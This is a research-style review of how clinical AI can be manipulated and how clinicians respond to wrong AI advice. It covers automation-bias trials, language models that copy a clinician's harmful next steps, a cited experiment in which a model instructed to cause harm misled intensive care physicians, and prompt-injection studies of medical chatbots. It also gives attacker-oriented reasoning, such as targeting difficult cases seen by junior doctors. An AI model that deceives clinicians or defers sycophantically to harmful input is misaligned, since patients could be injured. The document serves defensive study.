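In *Differences between human and machine perception in medical diagnosis*, Makino, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2022) provide evidence that people and neural networks use different information in the same scan. They blurred mammograms by varying amounts, which removes fine detail but leaves larger shapes. If blurring makes a reader, human or network, less accurate, that reader must have been using the fine detail. Ten radiologists each read 720 examinations, each shown at one of nine randomly chosen levels of blur, including none. Five networks read the same examinations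 at every level.

The answer depended on the type of abnormality. For soft-tissue lesions, such as masses, blurring made the networks worse at separating malignant cases from the rest but had no effect on the radiologists. The networks were therefore using fine detail that the radiologists ignored, much of it outside the areas the radiologists had marked as most suspicious. For microcalcifications, tiny specks of calcium, both did worse, so Makino and colleagues could not conclude that the networks and radiologists used different features. Pooling the two types of abnormality would have hidden this difference.

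An attacker could therefore mislead a network by disturbing the fine detail around a mass, without changing anything the radiologist uses. This is an inference, because Makino and colleagues blurred the images rather than attacking them. Such an attack might also affect how radiologists read microcalcifications, for which they too need the fine detail.

The protection exists only if a radiologist looks at the scan. If a hospital uses a model to decide which scans need a human reader, nobody looks at the scans it marks negative, so a radiologist has no chance to catch an attack that hides a cancer. A radiologist is also a weaker check if she sees the model's answer before forming her own opinion and it influences her.

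### Wrong advice without an attacker

That influence is called automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated recommendation and disregard evidence against it. Most experiments on it use advice that is wrong but not malicious. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms. Each mammogram came with a suggested score on BI-RADS, the standard scale for rating how suspicious a mammogram looks. The radiologists believed a new AI product had suggested the scores, but the researchers had chosen them.

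| Mammograms rated correctly | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced radiologists | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped here, unlike in Barrit and colleagues' experiment, but even the very experienced radiologists got most of the mammograms wrong when the suggestion was wrong.

The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and the wrong ones came among the next 40. A backdoored model would give its users a similar experience, with a long run of good answers before the one the attacker wants. The exact figures may not carry over to a real product, however, because the system was simulated and 12 of the last 40 suggestions were wrong, a higher rate than many hospitals would tolerate.

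Physicians who have studied the weaknesses of language models can also be misled by the models' errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025) reports a randomised trial in Pakistan with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

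Physicians who received error-free recommendations scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, and those who received recommendations with planted errors scored 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14 points (95% interval, 8.3 to 19.7). This difference is averaged over all the cases, including three in which both groups received good advice. If the two groups scored equally on those three, the loss in the three affected cases was about 28 points. Using the recommendations was optional, but about 70% of participants did so, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

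Wrong advice can also leave clinicians worse off than no advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a 2026 review of medical education, cites a simulated study in which incorrect AI recommendations made 223 healthcare professionals significantly less accurate than they were unaided. The review adds that non-specialists and junior trainees agree with wrong answers more often, and that people defer more when an answer is harder to check. An attacker who can choose the case would therefore do best to pick a difficult one handled by a junior doctor.

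### Whether explanations and warnings help

Doctors might be better able to spot a model's wrong answers if they can see the reasons behind them. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested this in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), a randomised study of 457 clinicians who diagnosed written cases of acute respiratory failure. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. Predictions from a deliberately biased model lowered their accuracy by 11.3 points. When the researchers added a saliency map of the chest X-ray, the loss was 9.1 points, a small enough improvement to be due to chance. The maps could highlight areas irrelevant to the diagnosis, which should have made the clinicians doubt the predictions.

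Explanations did not help much in a test with ordinary predictions either. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 systematic review, describes a study of 35 neurosurgeons who each read 25 brain MRI scans. The model's predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding a saliency map raised it to 88.5%, but this further gain was not statistically significant. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* concludes that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in incorrect recommendations.

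All these explanations accurately described what the model had done, as far as the method could show it. But an attacker can also manipulate the saliency map, and a language model can write a persuasive justification for any answer. If clinicians gain little from accurate explanations when the model is wrong, misleading explanations are unlikely to help them more.

Warnings about specific answers have worked better. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which 72 AI-trained physicians received recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained planted errors. One group saw only the recommendations, while the other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmarks and, for each case, a numerical rating and a traffic light. The rating was the average of ratings from three language models from different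 families. Physicians who saw the warnings scored 7.6 points higher (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9).

The interval is wide, but this is a practical measure that a hospital could adopt. How well it would work against an attacker depends on where the attack happens. If someone has tampered with one model, the three untouched models may well disagree with it. But all four models would receive the same false information if someone has planted a false allergy or test result in the patient's record, and the light could be green.

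### Physicians who overruled bad advice

Doctors do not always follow a bad recommendation. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, studied a system that recommends treatment to support blood pressure and circulation in patients with sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. When tested on the records of 6,928 patients, the system's recommendations were better overall than the treating doctors' decisions but significantly worse in complex cases. The researchers then asked 228 American critical care physicians to make six complex decisions with the system's imperfect advice.

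Physicians who saw a simple recommendation chose the optimal treatment in 56.3% of decisions, compared with 31.8% if they had always followed the system. Another group, given less prescriptive advice meant to leave more of the reasoning to the physician, chose it in 42.9%. A plain recommendation may be easier to reject than advice a doctor has to interpret.

These results and those of Barrit and colleagues both come from intensive care specialists, so a lack of expertise cannot easily explain why one group resisted and the other did not. The sepsis system made errors without aiming at any particular harm, while the conversational model had a harmful target for each decision and could respond to a physician's doubts. The ability to respond probably matters a great deal, because without it the physician's objections go unanswered. To test this, researchers could give physicians the same harmful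 options with and without a conversation.

Evidence from real clinics is limited but somewhat encouraging. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial with patients, examined whether physicians simply adopted what a chatbot had written. The researchers tried to classify clinical notes by whether the physician had used the chatbot, but did little better than guessing. They also found no significant differences in history-taking, examination, diagnosis, tests or treatment plans. If physicians had copied the chatbot wholesale, the notes would probably have been easier to tell apart. But the chatbot was meant to help, so the trial does not show what physicians would have done with a harmful report.

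### A model that repeats the doctor's opinion

Using two readers helps most when they make their errors independently. If a doctor and a model are each right 80% of the time on a yes-or-no diagnosis, and their errors are independent, they are right about 94% of the time when they agree. If the model just repeats the doctor's answer, they always agree but are right only 80% of the time, so the doctor feels more confident even though the diagnosis is no more likely to be correct.

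Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, found that language models' diagnoses shift toward a clinician's opinion when the models are shown it. They tested 21 configurations of eight models on 61 difficult published cases. Each model diagnosed the case alone, then again after reading a clinician's list of possible diagnoses and next steps. Although the prompt told the model to do its own analysis, the share of runs in which its list shared at least three diagnoses with an expert clinician's rose from 65.8% to 93.5%.

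The copying helps when the clinician is right. Expert lists made the models 20.4 percentage points more likely, on average, to include the correct diagnosis, although some of that gain came from simply repeating the list. Lists without the correct diagnosis made the models 5.4 points less likely to include it, with drops ranging from 29.8 points for GPT-4o to almost none for Gemini 3 Pro.

The misleading lists also contained harmful next steps, which clinicians had graded by severity. GPT-4o repeated 77.8% of the steps in the worst category, those that could lead to death. Gemini 3 Pro, on its high reasoning setting, repeated 11.1%.

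Lopez and colleagues reduced the problem by running each model 20 times and keeping only the recommendations that appeared in more than half of the runs. On average across the models, the share of potentially fatal steps that remained fell from 32.1% to 5.3%. Telling the model that the clinician was uncertain also recovered accuracy in the three models they tried. Both remedies target a clinician's mistaken opinion, but a false entry in the patient's record might well influence most of the 20 runs.

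The simplest precaution for a hospital is to record the doctor's and the model's assessments before either is given the other's. But their agreement is no evidence that they are right if someone has falsified the chart they both rely on.

### What patients and professionals say

Surveys and online posts show how much people say they trust medical AI and what worries them, but not whether a system is trustworthy.

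Nayan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Users' Security, Privacy, and Trust Concerns in Healthcare AI Systems*, collected 5.8 million posts and comments made in 14 medical Reddit communities from January 2020 to March 2026. They used a trained classifier to find 6,514 posts about security, privacy or trust in healthcare AI. A language model then sorted these by subject, and the researchers checked a sample by hand.

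Human oversight was the most common concern, at 31.6% of posts, followed by clinical safety at about 29%. Vulnerability to attack was the main theme of only 6.95%, or roughly 450 posts. Some of the people who raised it worried that AI tools have more access to patient records than they need, and that links to outside companies and cloud services give attackers more ways in. These worries are sensible because many attacks go through the software around a model.

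Reddit users are not a representative sample of patients or clinicians, and the number of posts about a danger does not measure its size. Answers may also depend on how researchers ask. Nayan and colleagues cite 15 focus groups in which patients did raise concerns about data integrity and security, as well as safety and choice. Studies of clinicians have found more concern about training, workflow, privacy and accountability.

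Many of the Reddit users were cautiously willing to accept AI in medicine with stronger safeguards, such as human oversight. However, physician oversight failed in about half of the decisions when Barrit and colleagues instructed their model to cause harm. Patients who trust an AI tool because a doctor checks it may be relying on oversight that has never been tested against deliberate interference.

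Patients can also misjudge the advice itself. The Russian news report *Почему мы доверяем медицинским советам ИИ даже больше, чем врачам*, from Rambler, describes experiments by Shruti Shekar and colleagues with 150 medical questions from an online forum. Participants rated answers from doctors and from GPT-3, a 2020 language model. Physicians had already classified the model's answers as more or less accurate.

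The participants could not reliably tell whether a doctor or an AI had written an answer. They trusted the accurate AI answers more when told that a doctor had written them. They rated the less accurate AI answers, some of which were potentially harmful, about as highly as the doctors' answers on every measure, including trust, and many said they would follow the advice. If someone tampered with a patient chatbot, patients might therefore trust its false answers as much as true ones.

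Results for patients may not apply to doctors, or vice versa. Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* discusses a 2026 *Nature Medicine* study, led by Xuhai Xu, on diagnosing skin conditions. In that study, AI explanations affected clinicians and lay people differently.

### Who people blame

Some of the Reddit posts asked who is accountable when AI contributes to a clinical error. The answer could influence how doctors respond to a suspicious recommendation. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants, including German physicians and lay people, read about a patient with ovarian cancer. Her doctor consults the hospital's usual AI system about her chemotherapy, and the dose he chooses harms her. The story had four versions, which differed in whether the system recommended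 a standard or nonstandard dose and whether the doctor accepted the recommendation.

As the title states, those who judge the case may hold the doctor less liable if she followed the advice. That gives a doctor who doubts a recommendation a reason to accept it anyway, particularly if she would have to justify overruling a system that her hospital has approved. The incentive is harmless when the system is right more often than she is, but it helps an attacker who has tampered with the system.

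Nobody tampers with the system in any version of Ella's story. If participants learned that an attacker had chosen the dose, they might judge the doctor more leniently and blame the hospital or supplier for failing to protect the system. They might also expect a competent doctor to have noticed, although most competent doctors in Barrit and colleagues' experiment did not.

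## Recorded manipulation of deployed systems, and what regulators require

Experiments show what an attacker could do to a clinical model, but published searches of incident databases and device reports have not found a confirmed attack on one in use. People have, however, falsified the inputs to older medical scoring systems when the score decided who received money or an organ.

### Incident databases

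In *What Is an AI Vulnerability, and Why Should We Care?* (2024), Tuovinen and Halunen searched six public databases in November 2023 for attacks on AI systems. They counted a case only if a reliable source reported it, somebody deliberately exploited a weakness in the AI itself, and real harm followed. Six cases qualified, and none involved a clinical model. In one, fraudsters got past the face recognition on a Chinese local tax system and made $77 million from false invoices. In another, Twitter users taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to post hateful messages.

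Another 27 cases partly met the conditions, most of them demonstrations by people who meant no harm. Tuovinen and Halunen expect that they missed some incidents, because the databases are poorly suited to this search. The only one devoted to AI vulnerabilities had fewer than 50 entries, and a few of those contained placeholder text or described a different case.

More recent medical entries need to be checked individually. Report 6852 in the AI Incident Database, which collects reports from the public, is Korea JoongAng Daily's *AI chatbot vulnerability produces unsafe medical recommendations, Korean research team finds* (2026). It covers Lee and colleagues' prompt injection experiment, which used simulated patients and did not involve an attack on a chatbot in use. The OECD's database also has an entry for the experiment, *Medical AI Chatbots Vulnerable to Prompt Injection Attacks, Risking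 Harmful Advice* (2026), so a tally of entries could count one laboratory study as two incidents. The newspaper article also reports that the harmful advice persisted in over 80% of cases for all three models, but in the study Claude 3 Haiku still gave it in only 14 of 36 dialogues.

OECD's *LLM Cybersecurity Risks in Healthcare Spotlighted* (2025) summarises an article warning about language models in radiology, and the monitor classifies it as a hazard because no harm had occurred. AI Incident Database's *Healthcare organizations* lists incidents that harmed such organisations, including an extortion campaign in which criminals used Anthropic's Claude Code but did not target a clinical model.

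Counts can also be far too low. The AI Incident Database counts 8,061 malfunctions of surgical robots, including 144 that ended in death, as one incident because they come from one study. An MIT tool can filter for incidents with malicious actors, but this does not make the counts reliable, because a language model assigned those labels from the submitted reports.

One unconfirmed account describes the kind of attack that researchers have simulated. According to AI Security Wire's *Incident Report*, which has no named author, somebody altered several hundred chest X-rays at an NHS trust in the east of England before a screening model read them. The account names neither the trust nor the supplier. Its details are also hard to reconcile, because the attack supposedly aimed for confident negative results, yet the supplier reportedly noticed scores bunching in the middle of the range. Without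 confirmation from the trust or a regulator, the account is not evidence that an attack took place.

### Recalls and adverse-event reports

The FDA keeps public databases of device recalls and of adverse events, which include malfunctions as well as injuries and deaths. Mitra, Hallajiyan and colleagues (2025), in *Systems-Theoretic and Data-Driven Security Analysis in ML-enabled Medical Devices*, found more than 1,460 adverse-event reports from 2015 to 2024 for devices that use machine learning. About 92% concerned malfunctions and 7.8% injuries. These were the most common problems:

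| Reported problem | Reports |
|---|---|
| Poor image quality | 421 |
| Not available | 295 |
| False negative result | 103 |
| High readings | 73 |
| Incorrect or imprecise result | 45 |
| Software problem | 42 |

Mitra and colleagues list no category for tampering. If someone altered a scan so that a model missed a cancer, the report, if anyone filed one, would probably be counted among the 103 false negatives.

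The recalls that Mitra and colleagues describe for devices with machine learning have ordinary causes, such as contaminated test kits and an app that could log the same glucose reading twice. Two recalls of insulin pumps concerned security. One affected more than 90,000 users because of a possible weakness in the pumps' remote controllers. The other covered more than 64,000 pumps that an unauthorised person nearby might have been able to connect to and control. Mitra and colleagues do not report that anyone had exploited either weakness.

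### What an empty record can show

If hospital staff recognised and reported one in every 100 manipulated predictions, there would be a 60% chance that the databases contained no reports after 50 manipulations.

Staff may well miss most manipulated images. The Straits Times' *Fake X-rays created by AI fool radiologists* describes a study in which 17 radiologists from six countries reviewed 264 X-rays, half of them generated by AI. When the radiologists did not know the study's purpose, only 41% noticed the fakes. Once they knew it, they distinguished real images from fake ones with 75% accuracy on average. The fakes were entirely artificial, so the figures may differ for edited real scans.

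Attacks on availability are much easier to notice. In June 2024, ransomware disabled the systems of Synnovis, a company that runs blood tests for London hospitals, and the hospitals postponed more than 10,000 outpatient appointments. The attackers also stole patient data. Although the attack was widely known, the investigation of the stolen data took nearly 18 months, and *Scale of Synnovis breach widens as Essex NHS Trust comes forward* (Scroxton, 2026) reports that another trust has since confirmed that its patients were affected. Secretly changing a few test results would have given the criminals much less leverage for a ransom.

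The lack of recorded attacks on clinical models could therefore mean that there have been none, or that there have been a few that nobody recognised. Frequent, clumsy attacks seem unlikely, because some of the attackers would probably have been caught, as others were when they manipulated simpler systems.

### Diagnosis codes that raise payments

Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people, pays hospitals according to the diagnosis group they assign to each stay. Silverman and Skinner studied patients with pneumonia and other respiratory infections in *Medicare Upcoding and Hospital Ownership* (2004). Between 1989 and 1996, the share of these patients in the highest-paying group rose by 10 percentage points at non-profit hospitals, 23 points at for-profit hospitals, and 37 points at hospitals that converted to for-profit ownership. Patients seem unlikely to have become so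 much sicker at one kind of hospital than at another.

Private insurers that cover Medicare patients have a similar incentive, because a statistical model turns each member's recorded diagnoses into a risk score, and a higher score brings a higher payment. In *Upcoding* (2020), Geruso and Layton estimated that members' scores were 6% to 16% higher than they would have been in the traditional public programme. Part of that difference may come from recording real illnesses more thoroughly, so it does not measure fraud. But a diagnosis exaggerated for payment stays in the patient's record, where it can mislead a clinical model or become training data for a later one.

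### Treatments and test results that raise transplant priority

Before 2002, US patients waiting for a liver gained priority if they were in intensive care. The University of Illinois paid $2 million in 2003 to settle allegations that its hospital had exaggerated how ill some patients were, including by placing them in intensive care, to move them up the list. Snyder found in *Gaming the Liver Transplant Market* (2010) that transplant centres used intensive care less once it no longer gave patients priority.

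The replacement was the MELD score, a statistical model that estimates the risk of death from liver disease using three blood results. One of them is creatinine, which rises when the kidneys fail. Dialysis lowers creatinine artificially, so the score set creatinine to its maximum of 4.0 milligrams per decilitre for patients on dialysis. The formula multiplies the natural logarithm of creatinine by 9.57. For a patient with a normal creatinine of 1.0, a false report of dialysis would add 9.57 × ln 4, or about 13 points, on a scale from 6 to 40.

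Germany also adopted the MELD score, and in 2012, after an anonymous phone tip, a scandal broke over false dialysis reports and other manipulated data at the university hospital in Göttingen. Auditors who reviewed liver transplants from 2010 and 2011 found serious breaches at four of the country's 24 programmes. A court acquitted the Göttingen surgeon of attempted manslaughter in 2015. The number of organ donors in Germany fell from 1,200 in 2011 to 876 in 2013. Other causes may have contributed, but the scandal probably reduced the number of donors as well as trust in the system.

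These cases show that clinicians and hospitals will manipulate the inputs to a clinical score when enough depends on it. The people responsible had permission to enter the data, which suggests that such manipulation is likely to come from insiders. Protecting a model only against outsiders would not have stopped them.

The documented gaming is good evidence about false entries in patient records but much weaker evidence about adversarial images. The MELD formula is public, so a doctor can work out with a calculator how a false entry will change the score. Nobody can do that for a neural network with millions of parameters. Exaggerating a diagnosis is also easier to excuse than altering the pixels of a scan, since an upcoder can claim it was an honest judgment.

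### The argument that real attackers take easier routes

People have raised MELD scores without using adversarial machine learning. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argue in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* that attackers generally use simple tactics against systems that rely on machine learning. Most attacks on medical images in research papers are calculated from gradients, which show how a model's error changes as each input changes.

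Apruzzese and colleagues found no incidents involving adversarial examples in the AI Incident Database. They then obtained data from a security company whose model detects phishing pages, which imitate real websites to steal passwords. In July 2022, the model was uncertain about some 9,000 phishing pages. The vast majority simply looked different from anything in its training data. In a small sample of the rest, the attackers had used tricks known for decades.

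Apruzzese and colleagues studied a 2021 contest in which teams tried to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible. The winners needed 320 queries and the third-placed team 608, and both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. Apruzzese and colleagues also reviewed 88 papers on adversarial machine learning from leading security conferences. Only three gave the cost of an attack in money, and none measured the human effort. They want researchers to base threat models on the money and effort an attack requires, because an attacker will choose the cheapest and easiest way to reach the goal.

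Researchers in other fields have reached similar conclusions. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) argues that these attacks are impractical against software that detects network intrusions, partly because the inputs constrain one another, as blood results do. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, a survey of 271 practitioners, takes a middle position. It concludes that all six attacks it examined could apply to systems in use, but that researchers often assume the attacker has information that is rarely available.

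In *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023), Raff, Benaroch and Farris advise most companies against building robust models, which cost more to train and are usually less accurate. They recommend cheaper protection outside the model where available, such as cryptographic signatures that reveal changes to training data. They consider a robust model worthwhile when attacks are frequent enough, or the resulting errors expensive enough, to outweigh the lost accuracy. The version Raff and colleagues published in October 2025 keeps this conclusion.

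The sceptics are probably right about patient records. A clerk who wants a model to overestimate a patient's risk can type in a false diagnosis, and has no reason to calculate the smallest change that would work. The argument is less decisive for scans because a convincing false scan is harder to make, though an attacker who can edit the files might find it easier to swap in another patient's scan.

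### Replies to the sceptics

Apruzzese and colleagues examined 9,000 pages about which the phishing detector was uncertain. A successful adversarial example can make a model completely confident in a wrong answer, so they would have missed any page that did this. Hospitals are less able to find such cases, since few have experts who check even a model's uncertain results for signs of an attack. Apruzzese and colleagues write "We cannot prove it (yet)" about whether real attackers compute gradients.

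Another reply is that crafted inputs take little effort to make once an attacker has access, and access to hospital equipment is not rare. Mitra and colleagues cite a study of 966 medical products that found 993 vulnerabilities, 160 of which had publicly available exploits. They also cite an FBI notice reporting that about 53% of connected devices in hospitals have known critical vulnerabilities. In their earlier analysis of 15 devices that use machine learning, they judged that an attacker could feed false data to 11, often through a connected camera, sensor or network.

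However, the same access would also let a criminal encrypt the hospital's files, which is how criminals usually make money from hospitals. Easily crafted inputs are useful mainly to someone who specifically wants a wrong prediction, such as a person who wants to harm a particular patient or has one of the financial motives that Finlayson and colleagues described.

AI that is good at hacking could also make hospital systems easier to break into. But it would make ransomware attacks easier too, so hospitals could face more attacks overall even if the number targeting predictions didn't rise.

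### AI agents as security auditors

The same skills could help a hospital test its own models. In *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors*, Eniolade (2026) gave three language models a clinical prediction model, patient data and written instructions for a security audit. Without human help, each agent had to write the code for four tests, combine the results into a score out of 100 and submit a report. The clinical models predicted either breast cancer from measurements of cell samples or death in intensive care from eight variables, such as heart rate and age.

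These are the reference scores for four of the six clinical models. Each test is scored from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

| Clinical model | Small input changes (weight 35%) | Membership inference (25%) | Calibration (20%) | Steps needed to change the answer (20%) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer, no defence | 0.004 | 0.991 | 0.622 | 0.974 | 56.8 |
| Breast cancer, adversarially trained | 1.000 | 0.983 | 0.544 | 0.999 | 90.4 |
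| Intensive care, no defence | 0.767 | 0.965 | 0.000 | 0.232 | 55.6 |
| Intensive care, adversarially trained | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.446 | 0.440 | 77.7 |

Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 each completed all 18 runs with results close enough to the reference scores. The older GPT-4o completed 11 of 18 (95% interval 39% to 80%). In its seven failed runs, it stopped before writing the report five times, submitted an empty file once, and once combined correct test results into a total of 34.8 instead of 56.8. The 18 runs cost about $12 with Claude, $8 with GPT-4.1 and $27 with GPT-4o.

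The experiment measured whether agents can carry out a specified audit, which is easier than deciding what to test. The instructions outlined each attack in pseudocode. All the clinical models were simple and used tables of numbers, and Eniolade notes that the task would need changes to cover neural networks that analyze scans. The audit also doesn't test for data poisoning or backdoors.

The total score can hide a serious weakness. The undefended breast cancer model had an AUC above 0.99 on unaltered data, but small changes to the inputs reduced it almost to 0. The model still scored 56.8. With these weights, a model that failed the first test completely but was perfect on the others would score 65, enough to be rated "conditional" instead of "not recommended". Eniolade devised the scoring system in a separate paper that has not been peer reviewed.

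A perfect score on the first test does not prove that a model is robust either. The attack was calculated on a simple surrogate model, so the adversarially trained models may have resisted it only because they differed too much from the surrogate. Eniolade acknowledges that the test cannot distinguish this from real robustness. A hospital should therefore look at the four results separately and treat a good one as a reason for further testing.

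An attacker with the same files could presumably get the same help for the same price. This supports the claim that crafted inputs are cheap to make once someone has access, at least for simple models.

### US law and FDA guidance

In the US, section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act imposes security duties on manufacturers of "cyber devices", which are broadly devices with software that can connect to the internet. A manufacturer that applies to sell one must submit a plan for finding and dealing with vulnerabilities after the device is on the market, maintain processes that give reasonable assurance that the device is secure, and provide a list of the device's software components. The section does not mention machine learning.

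The FDA's general guidance on device cybersecurity is final, and the agency reissued it in June 2025. It recommends that applications include a threat model, a security risk assessment and the results of tests such as penetration testing, in which specialists try to break into the device. It also advises manufacturers to consider how easily somebody could exploit a weakness instead of estimating the probability of an attack from past incidents, so a manufacturer that follows it cannot dismiss a threat just because no incidents have been recorded.

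The FDA published its 67-page draft guidance on AI-enabled devices in January 2025 (Al-Faruque, 2025, *FDA issues draft guidance on developing and managing AI-enabled devices*), and it was still a draft in April 2026. According to Mitra and colleagues, the threats it names include data poisoning, model theft, inputs designed to evade the model, data leaks and performance drift caused by an adversary. The FDA put the final version on its "B-list" of guidance that it intends to publish as resources permit. MedTech Dive reports that Michelle Tarver, director of the agency's device centre, has said that the centre still plans to issue it.

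FDA's similarly named *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) is already final. It is for manufacturers that want advance approval of specified updates to an AI model. Both draft and final guidance describe the agency's current thinking but do not bind manufacturers, who may meet the legal requirements in other ways.

### The EU AI Act

Article 15 of the EU AI Act is more explicit about attacks on models. It requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifecycle, and to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, they must also include measures against data poisoning, tampering with pretrained components, adversarial examples and attacks on confidentiality.

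The phrase "unauthorised third parties" fits an outsider who breaks into a scan archive better than a doctor who enters a false dialysis report in a system she is allowed to use. Measures against poisoned data or adversarial examples could still help against some insiders. But to prevent the kind of gaming seen in transplant medicine, a hospital would also need to audit the entries themselves.

A medical device that uses AI is generally high-risk under the Act if EU device law requires an outside body to assess it before sale. The 2026 Omnibus, a package of amendments that entered into force in July, postponed the duties for high-risk systems. These duties now apply from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws, including medical devices, and from 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses that the Act lists separately, such as recruitment.

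Until then, manufacturers must comply with the EU Medical Device Regulation. It requires them to develop software according to the state of the art, taking information security into account, and to specify the security measures that users need, including protection against unauthorised access. Unlike Article 15, it does not list attacks on machine learning models.

### Attack success rates and public device summaries

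None of these texts requires a manufacturer to measure an attack success rate. The AI Act comes closest. Article 15 requires the instructions for use to declare the system's accuracy and the metrics used to measure it, and Article 13 requires them to state the level of robustness and cybersecurity that the manufacturer has tested. A manufacturer could meet the second requirement by reporting an attack success rate, but the Act does not require one or set a maximum. It leaves it to the European Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods.

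NIST's 2025 taxonomy, by Vassilev and colleagues, gives manufacturers and regulators a common vocabulary for attacks and defences, but it is voluntary and sets no security threshold for devices to meet. A single threshold would also be hard to write. If a rule required an attack success rate below 5% without specifying the threat model, manufacturers could comply by testing against weak attackers.

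Doctors and patients can learn little about a device's security from the public record. When the FDA clears a device, it usually publishes a summary of the manufacturer's application. Mitra and colleagues examined these summaries for devices that use machine learning, with data up to April 2025. For more than 65% of the devices, the summary either gave no information about how the manufacturer had assessed security or described a method that the researchers considered inadequate. No summary before 2014 mentioned a security assessment, but mentions have become more common in recent years.

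A manufacturer may have done an assessment that isn't publicly described, because the full application is confidential. Manufacturers may also have good reasons to withhold details that would help an attacker. They could still publish the threat model they tested against and the attack success rate they measured without revealing how to reproduce the attack. For now, a hospital that wants this information has to ask the supplier before it buys the device, or run the tests itself.

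## How to weigh accuracy against resistance to manipulation

Suppose the screening hospital has asked two suppliers how their models perform under attack. Model A is more accurate on ordinary scans, but Model B, which its developers hardened with adversarial training, makes fewer mistakes when somebody alters a scan. In 2018, Finlayson and colleagues called this an ethical conundrum and argued that quantifying the trade-off could help people make better decisions. Net benefit, a measure already used to compare clinical models, can quantify much of it. All the numbers below for the hospital and its models are invented.

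### Net benefit

The measure comes from *Decision curve analysis* (2006), in which Vickers and Elkin wanted to judge a model by its clinical consequences using only the data from its test. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, give the formula:

net benefit = sensitivity × prevalence − (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence) × w

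The first term is the number of true positives per patient, and the second is the number of false positives per patient multiplied by w. Vickers and colleagues compare the result to a trader's profit, where true positives are income, false positives are costs in a foreign currency, and w is the exchange rate.

The exchange rate, w, depends on the lowest risk at which a doctor would act. If she would order a follow-up test for any patient with at least a 10% risk, the odds at that threshold are 1 to 9, so w is 1/9. She accepts up to nine unnecessary tests for each case she finds. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) describes a 10% threshold for advanced surgery on ovarian tumours, though clinicians from different countries gave thresholds from 5% to 40%.

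Model A, the hospital's original model, produces 450 true positives and 950 false positives among 10,000 patients. At a 10% threshold, its net benefit is 450 − 950/9, or 344, which is equivalent to finding 344 sick patients with no false alarms.

A hospital could also follow up every patient or none. *Decision-Making under Miscalibration* (2022) defines a model's clinical utility as its net benefit minus the net benefit of the better of these two policies. Following up nobody has a net benefit of 0, and following up all 10,000 patients has a net benefit of 500 − 9,500/9, or −556, so model A's utility equals its net benefit, 344. At a 40% threshold, w is 2/3 and model A's net benefit falls to −183. Only 32% of the model's positives are correct, so a doctor who acts only on risks above 40% should not act on those positives.

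### When the hardened model finds more cases

A share q of the 500 sick patients are manipulated, meaning that somebody has altered their scans to hide the disease. Model A has 90% sensitivity on ordinary scans but loses 80% of its detections among manipulated patients. Model B has 86% sensitivity on ordinary scans and loses 20% of its detections among manipulated patients. The four-point difference is within the range that experiments on adversarial training have measured.

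Eighty per cent of A's 450 detections is 360, and 20% of B's 430 is 86, so

cases A finds = 450 − 360q

cases B finds = 430 − 86q

Without a model, the hospital's clinicians find 75% of cases, or 375. We assume for now that the altered scans do not mislead them. Specificity is 90% in all three scenarios, so false positives do not affect the comparisons.

| Share of sick patients manipulated | Model A | Model B | Clinicians alone |
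|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 450 | 430 | 375 |
| 7.3% | 424 | 424 | 375 |
| 20.8% | 375 | 412 | 375 |
| 64% | 220 | 375 | 375 |
| 100% | 90 | 344 | 375 |

The models tie when 274q = 20, where q is the share of sick patients whose inputs are manipulated. That makes q 7.3%, or about 37 of the 500 sick patients. If q is above 20.8%, the hospital would find more cases by switching model A off. Model B helps until q reaches 64%. If somebody manipulated every sick patient's input, A's net benefit at the 10% threshold would be 90 − 106 = −16, which is worse than following up nobody.

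Hardening might also lower specificity. If B's specificity were 88%, it would produce 190 more false positives than A, which would count as much as 21 missed cases at the 10% threshold. The models would then tie at 15%.

The attack test may also have overstated B's resistance to manipulation, as earlier tests did for several defences that failed once attackers adapted to them. If a better attack removed 60% of B's detections instead of 20%, the tie point would move to about 20%.

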